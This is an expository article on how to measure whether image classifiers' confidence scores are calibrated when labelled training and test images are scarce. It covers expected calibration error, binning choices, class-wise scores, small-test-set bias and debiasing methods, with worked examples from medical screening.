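# Measuring the Reliability of Image-Classifier Confidence When Labelled Images Are Few

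## What a classifier's confidence is and why few labels put it in doubt

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" and "dog" or "healthy retina" and "diseased retina". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn from example images that people have labelled with the right class. Along with the class, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, its confidence, which people tend to read as the probability that the answer is right.

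That number matters most when someone acts on it. A hospital can let software settle the clear images and send the doubtful ones to a doctor, an arrangement known as decision referral. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated it on past mammograms (X-ray images of the breast): the radiologist received the suspicious cases and the ones on which the algorithm had low confidence. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women in the German screening programme, where a commercial system tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read the tagged examinations, and found cancer in 45 of 262,055, or about one in 5,800. (That count leaves out any cancer that software and radiologists both missed.)

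Referral of this kind helps only if the classifier is wrong more often when its confidence is low. This is much less certain when the network was trained on few labelled images, as is common in medicine, where labelling each image takes a specialist's time.

### From pixels to a confidence

A network might sort photographs of retinas into healthy, mild disease and severe disease. Its input is a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so even a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them. The numbers pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights and adds up the products. Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings*, used a small network of a common type, with three layers of filters that respond to local patterns, a layer of 256 units that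 combines those responses, and an output layer with one unit per class.

The output layer produces the logits, which are raw scores, one per class, and can be any positive or negative number. Suppose the logits for the retina are 2 for healthy, 1 for mild and 0 for severe. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and $K$ is the number of classes. The three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, here healthy, and its confidence is that probability, 0.665. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) describes this maximum softmax probability as the standard baseline for predicting when a classifier will fail.

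Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the confidence, since the extra factor cancels in the division. Doubling the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 4, 2 and 0 raises the confidence from 0.665 to 0.867, while the predicted class stays the same. So two networks can give the same answers with quite different confidence. Although the softmax always produces positive numbers that sum to one, answers with confidence 0.665 aren't guaranteed to be right about two times in three.

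### Training, and the images it needs

Training sets the network's weights. For each labelled image, the training procedure computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave the true class. If the retina is healthy, the loss is $-\ln 0.665 = 0.41$. If it has mild disease, the loss is 1.41, and if it has severe disease, 2.41. The procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average loss over the training images, and repeats this many times.

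The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For a healthy retina, the derivatives are −0.335 for healthy, 0.245 for mild and 0.090 for severe, so training raises the healthy logit and lowers the other two. The derivatives shrink as the probability of the true class approaches 1, but they never reach 0, because the softmax of finite logits is always less than 1.

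Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that once a network classifies almost all of its training images correctly, it can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. In the example, doubling the logits raises the confidence and lowers the loss on the healthy retina from 0.41 to 0.14. If a new photograph had the same logits but showed mild disease, the doubling would raise its loss from 1.41 to 2.14. Training doesn't use new photographs, so their higher loss can't counteract the inflated confidence.

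For this reason, researchers divide their labelled images into three separate sets. They use the training set to fit the weights, the calibration set, which is kept out of training, to correct the confidence afterwards, and the test set only to measure the result. Checking confidence on the training images would be badly misleading. In Valdenegro-Toro's experiments, almost every method was well calibrated on its own training images but miscalibrated on test images when the training set was small.

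When labels are scarce, enlarging one of these sets leaves too few images to spare for the others. With ten classes and ten images per class, moving two images per class into a calibration set removes a fifth of the training data and still provides only 20 images for calibration. *Classifier Ensemble for Efficient Uncertainty Calibration of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the observation that many real situations with limited data have no dedicated calibration set.

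The usual measure of scarcity is the number of labelled training images per class. Valdenegro-Toro trained networks on 1, 5, 10, 50, 100, 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000 images per class, drawing the images at random and repeating each size five times. "Few" in experiments like this means anything from one to a few hundred. At the bottom of the range, the entire training set for a ten-class problem is ten pictures. Four public datasets, each with ten classes, do most of the work:

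- MNIST consists of handwritten digits in greyscale, 28 by 28 pixels, and is the easiest of the four.
- Fashion-MNIST replaces the digits with items of clothing. *Fashion-MNIST* (2017) introduced it as a drop-in substitute with the same image size and splits, which are 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, as *Machine learning development for quantum computing and neutrino physics* (2026) sets out.
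- CIFAR-10 has colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels. Krizhevsky, who created it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, gives 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has digits from photographs of house numbers, also 32 by 32 pixels, with 73,257 training and 26,032 test images in the catalogue of the software library TensorFlow.

Scarcity in these experiments is artificial. A researcher can discard nearly all the training images and still measure confidence on thousands of test images, but a clinic with only 200 labelled scans has no such test set.

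### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

"Good confidence" can mean several things, and a classifier can do well on one and badly on another.

Accuracy is simply the share of answers that are right, and it doesn't involve the confidence at all. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In the example that Guo and colleagues give, out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Written out, with $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true class and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, perfect calibration means

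$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

The most common summary of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence.

Ranking is how well confidence places right answers above wrong ones. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measures it with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is what random confidence values would give on average.

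Imagine two classifiers, A and B, that each get eight out of ten retinal photographs right.

| | Confidence on the 8 right answers | Confidence on the 2 wrong answers | Accuracy | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% | perfect | 0.5 |
| Classifier B | 0.99 | 0.95 | 80% | poor | 1 |

Which classifier is more useful depends on the hospital's rule. If the hospital sends the least confident fifth of the photographs to a doctor, only the order of the confidences matters, and B is ideal because the doctor gets exactly the two errors. If the hospital sends every photograph with confidence below 0.9, the values themselves matter. With B it then sends none and misses both errors, while with A it sends all ten.

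In *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017) ranked real retinal photographs by uncertainty and referred the most uncertain 20%. Accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, against about 87% when they referred photographs at random. They had 35,126 training images, so labels were not scarce, and they measured uncertainty with dropout rather than the plain softmax. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, a 2026 study, reported an accuracy of 92.4% with no referral, 95.1% on the remaining images after referring 10%, and 98.2% after referring 20%.

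*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) provides a benchmark for judging those gains. If a classifier with accuracy $a$ answers only a fraction $c$ of the images, a perfect confidence ranking would give an accuracy on those images of 1 when $c \le a$, and $a/c$ otherwise. The skin-lesion classifier was wrong on 7.6% of images, so with a perfect ranking, referring 10% would have caught every error. The actual 10% referral caught around 42% of the errors, and the 20% referral about 81%. Both results are far better than chance but well short of ideal. Some of the shortfall may come from images so ambiguous that no score could sort them.

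The meaning of a confidence value can change with the images, which weakens rules that depend on the value itself. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's mammography system on live cases at 12 British screening sites, the images differed enough from the earlier data that the decision threshold needed recalibration.

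Improving calibration usually does little for ranking. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single fitted number, on three types of network. Calibration error fell for all three, but the distance from a perfect ranking hardly changed. *ShiftGuard* (2026) also distinguishes whether confidence values can be read as probabilities from how well they rank. Accuracy and ranking are also easy to confuse. A popular ranking score averages the error rate as the classifier answers more and more of the images, and *A Canary in the Neural Mine* notes that a more accurate model scores better on it regardless of how well its confidence ranks. The paper therefore subtracts the best value attainable at the model's accuracy. This problem especially affects comparisons across training-set sizes, since accuracy changes at every size.

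### Two sources of uncertainty

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of lecture notes for students, gives the standard division of a classifier's uncertainty into the part that more labels would remove and the part that would remain.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, so collecting more labelled images does not reduce it. For example, a retinal photograph may show marks so faint that two specialists label it differently.

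Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. Suppose someone trains a cat-and-dog classifier on ten photographs, and all five cats are tabbies. Many different settings of the weights fit those photographs perfectly, but some may classify a hairless cat as a cat and others as a dog, even if the photograph is clear and a person would easily recognise the animal. More varied training images would resolve this uncertainty.

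Label scarcity is therefore mainly a problem of epistemic uncertainty, more or less by definition. It also affects networks that estimate the noise in their data, because they have to learn the noise level from the same few images. In a toy problem in the lecture notes, where networks fit a noisy curve, estimates of both epistemic uncertainty and noise could be unstable when the training set was small.

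Ideally, the classifier with ten training photographs would give confidences near 0.5 on most new animals, and these would rise as photographs were added to its training set. The lecture notes present this as the expected behaviour, but cross-entropy doesn't enforce it, because the loss depends only on the training images. A network can fit ten images very quickly, and further training then mostly inflates its confidence.

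In 2021, Valdenegro-Toro found that networks trained on fewer images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 became less confident, as they should, but their calibration error on test images grew. The most natural reading is that accuracy fell faster than confidence. Calibration error alone can't establish this, because it measures the size of the gap between the two but not its sign.

Methods for producing the confidence differ in which kind of uncertainty they are meant to capture. The plain softmax, with or without a temperature correction, does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages predictions from many copies of one network, each with random units switched off, is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty. The logit-noise model, in which the network learns how noisy its own logits are, is meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. In theory, Monte Carlo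 dropout should therefore help most when labels are few.

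## Calibration error: definition, calculation and blind spots

Comparing these methods requires a measure of how much confidence differs from accuracy. Lane (2025) counted 82 major metrics in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) write in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that the expected calibration error (ECE) is still the most widely used. ECE is easy to compute, but a useless classifier can get a perfect score.

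### Which probabilities have to be right

The earlier definition of perfect calibration, $\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$, conditions only on the confidence, which is the largest of the network's probabilities. *Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) calls this confidence calibration and distinguishes it from two other conditions.

Class-wise calibration applies to the probability of each class, whether or not the network predicts that class:

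$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid \hat{p}_k = q) = q \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every } q$$

Among all retinal photographs that get a probability of 0.1 for severe disease, one in ten should show severe disease. Full calibration applies to the whole list of probabilities at once:

$$\mathbb{P}(Y = k \mid \hat{\mathbf{p}} = \mathbf{q}) = q_k \quad \text{for every class } k \text{ and every list } \mathbf{q}$$

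Under full calibration, among all photographs given predicted probabilities of exactly 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, 66.5% should be healthy, 24.5% should show mild disease and 9% should show severe disease. Full calibration implies the other two conditions, and all three are equivalent when there are only two classes.

With three classes they come apart. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, give an example of a classifier that makes only two different predictions, equally often. With the retinal classes filled in, it looks like this:

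| | Healthy | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction: reported probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| First prediction: actual frequency | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Second prediction: reported probability | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Second prediction: actual frequency | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The confidence is always 0.6. The answer "healthy" is right 70% of the time and "mild" 50% of the time, which averages to 60%, so confidence calibration holds exactly. Yet the probabilities are wrong for every class. A fifth of the photographs with a reported probability of 0 for severe disease do show severe disease. This error would matter a great deal to a hospital that uses the probability to decide who needs urgent treatment.

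Vaicenavicius and colleagues also constructed a classifier with six different predictions that is both confidence-calibrated and class-wise calibrated, but not fully calibrated. Full calibration is hard to check in practice because few test images share nearly the same list of probabilities. Lane notes that dividing the space of possible lists into bins would probably leave most bins empty or almost empty.

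Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, object to confidence calibration on practical grounds. A patient who hears "disease D, with probability 0.6" wants to know how often people who got that same answer have disease D. Confidence calibration averages over everyone who got 0.6, whatever the disease. In their example, a classifier always reports 0.6, but is right 20% of the time when it predicts one disease and 100% of the time when it predicts the other. If the two predictions are equally common, the overall accuracy is 60% and the ECE is 0, even though the reported confidence is off by 40 percentage points for both diseases.

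A real network, a 50-layer ResNet (a common design for image classifiers), behaved similarly on CIFAR-10. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, the average confidence of 0.545 nearly matched the accuracy. But the accuracy was about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another. Gupta and Ramdas tested four network designs and found the calibration error was often two to three times as large when they computed it separately for each predicted class.

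### Computing the error

No finite test set contains enough images with exactly the same confidence to estimate the accuracy at that value. The ECE therefore groups similar values. The usual procedure, which Guo and colleagues followed with 15 bins, is:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals of equal width, called bins.
2. Put each test image into the bin that contains its confidence.
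3. In each bin, compute the average confidence and the accuracy.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two, the bin's gap.
5. Multiply each gap by the bin's share of the test images, and add up the results.

As a formula, with $B_m$ for the images in bin $m$ and $n$ for the number of test images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

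Suppose there are 100 test images and five bins, of which the lowest two are empty.

| Bin | Images | Right answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 60 | 45 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.1200 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 25 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 15 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.0150 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.1725, or 17.25%. For comparison, Guo and colleagues found values between 4% and 10% for most of the networks they tested. Their 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 4.6% on CIFAR-10 and 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where they had 450 training images per class instead of 4,500. (This isn't a clean test of label scarcity, since telling 100 classes apart is also harder.)

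The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.20. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters more than the average. It does not depend on how many images are in the bin. If the example had one more image, correctly classified with confidence 0.35, that image would be alone in its bin with a gap of 0.65. The maximum calibration error would more than triple, while the ECE would only rise to 0.177.

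A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its confidence. In the example, the points are (0.95, 0.75), (0.75, 0.60) and (0.50, 0.40). A perfectly calibrated classifier would have all its points on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, as in all three bins here, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Lane recommends placing each point at the bin's mean confidence, since the middle of the bin can be misleading if the images are bunched at one end.

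A reliability diagram doesn't show how many images are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent half the test set or three images. An overview of calibration by appliedAI, a German organisation, therefore adds a histogram of the confidence values.

### When the error is just confidence minus accuracy

Over all 100 images in the example, the mean confidence is 0.8325 and the accuracy is 0.66. The difference is 0.1725, exactly the ECE. To see why, write the difference as a sum over the bins:

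$$\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)$$

This is the formula for the ECE without the absolute value. Since confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, taking the absolute value changes nothing.

Suppose that 9 of the 15 answers in the lowest bin were right instead of 6. The accuracy in that bin would be 0.60, so its gap would still be 0.10, but the bin would now be underconfident. The ECE would stay at 0.1725, while the difference between mean confidence and overall accuracy would fall to 0.8325 − 0.69 = 0.1425. The ECE is never smaller than this difference, and it is larger whenever some bins are overconfident and others underconfident. For example, if half the predictions have confidence 0.9, half have 0.5, and both halves are right 70% of the time, the mean confidence equals the accuracy but the ECE is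 0.20.

If a network is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Comparing these two averages also shows the direction of the error, which the ECE does not. Lane lists a signed version of the ECE that leaves out the absolute value. Either the two averages or the signed ECE would show whether overconfidence explains the rise in calibration error that Valdenegro-Toro found with fewer training images.

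### Where to put the bin edges

Bins of equal width can hold very unequal numbers of images. For the 50-layer ResNet that Gupta and Ramdas tested, about 92% of predictions fell in the top bin of ten. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues note in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) that one or two bins typically contribute most of the ECE because networks tend to be very confident.

The alternative is equal-mass bins, with the edges placed so that each bin holds the same number of images. In the example with 100 images, five equal-mass bins would hold 20 images each, and the 60 most confident images would be spread over three bins instead of one. But where predictions are sparse, a single bin may cover a wide range of confidence. When Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, their ranking of calibration methods was considerably more stable with equal-mass bins.

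Gaps of opposite sign can cancel within either kind of bin. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 holds 20 images. Ten have confidence 0.81 and are all classified correctly, and ten have confidence 0.89, of which seven are classified correctly. The mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. If the bin were split at 0.85, each half would have a gap of 0.19.

Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that this can go almost as far as one likes. However someone chooses the bins, there are cases in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also proved that binning never makes the error larger, provided the test set is unlimited. (With a limited test set, chance differences between confidence and accuracy push the measured error up.)

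The effect was also large in practice. Kumar and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and corrected its confidence using held-out images. The calibration error on 25,000 other images was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. They used a version of the score that squares the gaps, but reported the same pattern for the ordinary ECE.

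A very small change in the probabilities can also change the ECE drastically. Suppose a test set is half cats and half dogs, and a network gives every photograph a cat probability of exactly 0.5. The ECE is 0. If the network instead gives every cat 0.501 and every dog 0.499, the ECE rises to 0.499, because all the photographs given 0.501 are cats and all those given 0.499 are dogs. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use an example of this form to argue that the ECE is a poor measure. Binning doesn't solve the problem. With an even number of bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the cats from the dogs, and the ECE is still 0.499. With an odd number, all the photographs fall in the middle bin and the ECE is 0.

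Part of the jump seems justified, since the new network separates cats from dogs perfectly but with confidence only slightly above 50%. But the result should not depend on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Gopalan and Hu discuss an alternative, the smooth calibration error, which changes only slightly when the probabilities change slightly and stays close to 0 in this example.

### Scoring every class

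The ECE only uses the probability of the predicted class. The class-wise ECE uses all of them. For each class, it sorts the images into bins by the probability of that class, compares the average probability in each bin with the share of images that belong to the class, and weights the gaps as before. It then averages the results over the $K$ classes:

$$\text{class-wise ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{freq}(B_{m,k}) - \text{prob}(B_{m,k})\bigr|$$

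Here $B_{m,k}$ contains the images whose probability for class $k$ falls in bin $m$. For the retinal classifier with two predictions, the average gap is 0.1 for healthy, 0.1 for mild and 0.2 for severe. The class-wise ECE is therefore 0.133, while the ordinary ECE is 0.

Kull and colleagues found the same kind of discrepancy in a network trained on CIFAR-10, after correcting its confidence with temperature scaling. To test whether the remaining error could be due to chance, they replaced the true labels with labels drawn at random from the network's own probabilities, for which the network is perfectly calibrated by construction. Out of 10,000 such draws, 170 gave a higher ECE than the real labels did, so an ECE that high was unlikely to arise by chance, but possible. For the class-wise ECE, the share was below one in 10,000. The network gave too much probability to some classes and too little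 to others, and a single temperature can't correct both.

Researchers can reach opposite conclusions depending on which of the two scores they use. Nixon and colleagues tested histogram binning on an ImageNet network, once with all classes pooled and once with each class separate. Histogram binning replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on held-out images.

| | No correction | Classes pooled | Classes separate |
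|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Calibration error computed by class | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

The separate correction does worse than no correction on the ECE but best of the three on the class-based score. In each row, the best-scoring correction groups the probabilities the same way the score does, so some of its advantage may come from that match.

Nixon and colleagues call the class-wise score the static calibration error when the bins have equal width, and the adaptive calibration error when they have equal mass. Equal-mass bins all have the same weight, so the adaptive calibration error is the average gap over all bins and classes. Both scores are still in use, for example in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Values from different papers may not be comparable. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*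 (2022) points out that a widely used program computes the static calibration error differently from the paper that introduced it.

Class-wise scores can understate miscalibration when there are many classes, because most of the probabilities are close to 0 and their tiny gaps pull the average down. A thresholded version reduces this effect by leaving out probabilities below a cutoff such as 0.01, but it could also leave out a rare and dangerous disease. If a network gives such a disease a probability of 0.001 and it occurs in 1% of those cases, the network underestimates the risk tenfold, but the gap is only 0.009.

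### Low error without useful confidence

A classifier can have an ECE of 0 without using the images at all. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten pictures, seven of cats, two of dogs and one of a toad. A classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 is right seven times out of ten, so its ECE is 0. If it reports the frequencies of all three classes (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) for every picture, it also satisfies full calibration. On a dataset with ten equally common classes, such as CIFAR-10, the equivalent classifier gives every class a probability of 0.1.

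As appliedAI notes, a classifier can be right every time and still be badly calibrated. If there are ten classes and its confidence is always just above 0.1, its ECE is close to 0.9.

This matters when comparing training-set sizes. Suppose a network trained on one image per class is right on 30% of test images and always has a confidence of 0.30, while the same network trained on thousands of images is right on 92% and has an average confidence of 0.96. The weak network has an ECE of 0 and the strong one an ECE of at least 0.04. But the weak network's confidence, like classifier A's in the earlier example, doesn't help a doctor decide which images to check. A method that lowers a few-label network's confidence on every image can therefore lower its ECE without making the confidence more informative.

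Reporting accuracy next to the ECE exposes the weak network, but it isn't enough in general. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, measured a popular pretrained network's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They then used that accuracy as the confidence for every prediction on 40,000 other photographs, leaving the predicted classes unchanged.

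| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.14% | 9.42% |
| With temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59% |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.14% | 0.18% |

By these two measures, the constant confidence is clearly the best of the three. Yet its AUROC is only 0.5, because it is the same for right and wrong answers. Its negative log-likelihood, which depends on the probability given to each image's true class, is also much worse, at 1.45 compared with 0.57 for temperature scaling. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report only accuracy and variants of the ECE. They don't dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they recommend always reporting a score such as the negative log-likelihood as well.

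A good method can also have a poor ECE. In the experiments of *JUCAL* (2026), one method corrected the confidence of several networks and then averaged their predictions. It came second overall on the other scores but was among the worst on ECE. The paper still treats a very high ECE as a sign that a classifier's uncertainty estimates are inaccurate.

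## How a small test set distorts the measured calibration error

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier almost always gets an ECE above 0 on a test set, and the smaller the test set, the higher its ECE tends to be. Benchmark studies of label scarcity mostly avoid this problem by testing on thousands of images. A clinic that sets aside 100 of its 200 labelled scans for testing may get an ECE several times higher than a published figure for an equally well calibrated network.

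### Chance gaps count as errors

Suppose a classifier is right exactly 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.8, and ten test images get that confidence. Eight right answers is the most likely outcome, but its probability is only 30%. Otherwise, the bin has a gap of at least 0.1 by chance. Because the ECE uses absolute values, bins with too many right answers and bins with too few both add to the total instead of cancelling out.

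The size of this effect is easy to estimate. In a bin of $n_m$ images with true accuracy $a$, the measured accuracy varies around $a$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n_m}$. If the variation is roughly normal, the average absolute deviation is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with $M$ equally filled bins and $n$ test images, this gives

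$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With 15 bins and an accuracy near 0.8 in each, the results are:

| Test images | Images per bin | Expected ECE | Standard deviation of the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| 300 | 20 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 67 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 667 | 0.012 | 0.002 |

The true calibration error is 0 in every row, but with 150 images the expected ECE is five times its standard deviation. The measured error therefore comes mainly from a consistent upward bias rather than chance variation between test sets, so averaging over many small test sets wouldn't remove it.

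For a given accuracy, the bias is largest when every bin holds the same number of images. Real networks often put most images in the top bin, where accuracy is also high, and both the uneven spread and the high accuracy reduce the bias.

The dependence on accuracy distorts comparisons between training-set sizes. Suppose two networks are perfectly calibrated, but one was trained on few labels and has 60% accuracy in every bin, while the other was trained on many labels and has 95%. On 300 test images, the formula gives an ECE of about 0.09 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so calibration would seem to improve with more labels even though it is perfect in both networks.

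Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022) measured the bias by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. They fitted curves to the outputs of ten real networks, drew artificial test sets from those curves, and compared the measured root-mean-square calibration error with the true one, which they could calculate. With 5,000 images and a perfectly calibrated model, the usual equal-width bins could give an error about 2 percentage points too high. With 200 images, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidence values were distributed.

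The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models and generally shrank as the true error grew. This is expected because, if a bin's true gap is 0.3, a chance deviation of 0.1 in either direction doesn't change the gap's sign, so the deviations cancel on average. A small test set therefore raises the measured error of a well-calibrated method much more than that of a poorly calibrated one, which makes the difference between them look smaller.

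Using fewer bins reduces the gaps between confidence and accuracy that arise by chance, but it lets more of the true error cancel within each bin. Chance gaps raise the measured error and cancellation lowers it, so the result can be too high or too low. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the test set, so the customary 15 won't suit every test set. Equal-mass bins consistently gave less biased estimates than equal-width ones.

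### Subtracting the expected gap

If chance adds a predictable amount to the error, one remedy is to subtract it. This works best with squared gaps, because the expected contribution of chance to a squared gap is simply the variance of the measured accuracy. Kumar and colleagues analysed a correction of this kind that came from weather forecasting:

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\left[\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}(B_m)\,\bigl(1-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

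If a bin has ten images, eight right answers and a mean confidence of 0.9, its squared gap is 0.01 and the correction is 0.16/9 = 0.018, so the bin contributes about −0.008. The squared error of a single bin cannot be negative, but positive and negative contributions cancel over many bins, and the expected total for a perfectly calibrated classifier is 0.

Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of test images needed for a reasonable estimate grows in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only in proportion to the square root of that number with the correction. The proof assumes that every bin receives at least half of an equal share of the images, which is often untrue of equal-width bins. The correction also reduces only the error due to chance, so it can't recover errors that cancel inside a bin.

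The ordinary ECE is harder to correct because its absolute values have no such simple correction formula. Kumar and colleagues propose a heuristic that simulates new accuracies for each bin around the measured ones, calculates how much the ECE rises on average, and subtracts that increase from the original ECE. They tested it by drawing 1,000 small samples from a pool of 47,000 ImageNet images and 1,000 from a pool of 7,000 CIFAR-10 images. The corrected values were much closer to the full pool's ECE than the uncorrected ones, particularly with few images or many bins.

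For well-calibrated classifiers, however, this heuristic leaves more than half of the bias in place. The measured accuracies already differ from the confidences by chance, and the simulation adds a second, independent round of chance error of equal size. Together, the two rounds make the average absolute gap $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as one round does. The heuristic estimates the bias from this increase, so its estimate is only 41% of the real bias. In the example with 150 images, the correction would reduce the expected ECE from 0.101 to about 0.059, although the true value is 0.

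### Choosing the bins from the data

Roelofs and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call the sweep. It starts with two equal-mass bins and checks that accuracy does not fall from the less confident bin to the more confident one. It repeats the check with three bins, four, and so on, until accuracy falls from one bin to the next, and then uses the last number of bins before the fall. A fall suggests that the bins have become so small that chance dominates their measured accuracy.

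This assumes that true accuracy never decreases as confidence increases. Roelofs and colleagues argue that training with cross-entropy should produce this pattern, at least with unlimited data. The assumption seems riskier for a network trained on ten images per class, which might give its highest confidence to a group of images it consistently misclassifies.

In the simulations based on real networks, the average absolute bias was 0.35 for the sweep and 0.50 for the debiased estimator (evidently in percentage points), both with equal-mass bins. The sweep's advantage was greatest on small test sets. But the comparison probably overstates that advantage, because every accuracy curve in those simulations was increasing by construction, as the sweep assumes. For perfectly calibrated models, the debiased estimator was less biased than the sweep. The best number of bins for those models was four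 or fewer, and the sweep used too many.

The choice of estimator can change which correction method a researcher picks. For each of the ten networks, Roelofs and colleagues compared three ways of correcting the confidence, including temperature scaling. They again used the fitted curves to determine which correction was truly best. Choosing by the ordinary binned error led to that correction for three networks, compared with seven when choosing by the sweep.

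### Fitting a curve instead

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, measure calibration error by fitting a curve that predicts accuracy from confidence on the test images, then averaging its distance from the diagonal. The ordinary ECE is a special case in which the curve consists of separate segments, one per bin, each with a slope of 1. Cross-validation can therefore choose the number of bins by fitting the curve on part of the test set, checking it on the rest, and keeping the number that predicts best.

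The approach also allows smoother curves. A rigid curve can miss the true shape, while a flexible one follows the noise. To compare them, Kängsepp and colleagues used CIFAR-5m, a collection of five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10, and estimated the true curve from a million of them. The table gives the average distance between the fitted and true curves, for networks whose confidence they had already corrected:

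| Curve | 1,000 test images | 3,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 equal-mass bins | 0.0133 | 0.0085 | 0.0066 |
| Bins chosen by the sweep | 0.0114 | 0.0076 | 0.0068 |
| Bins chosen by cross-validation | 0.0115 | 0.0082 | 0.0059 |
| Connected straight lines | 0.0080 | 0.0062 | 0.0046 |

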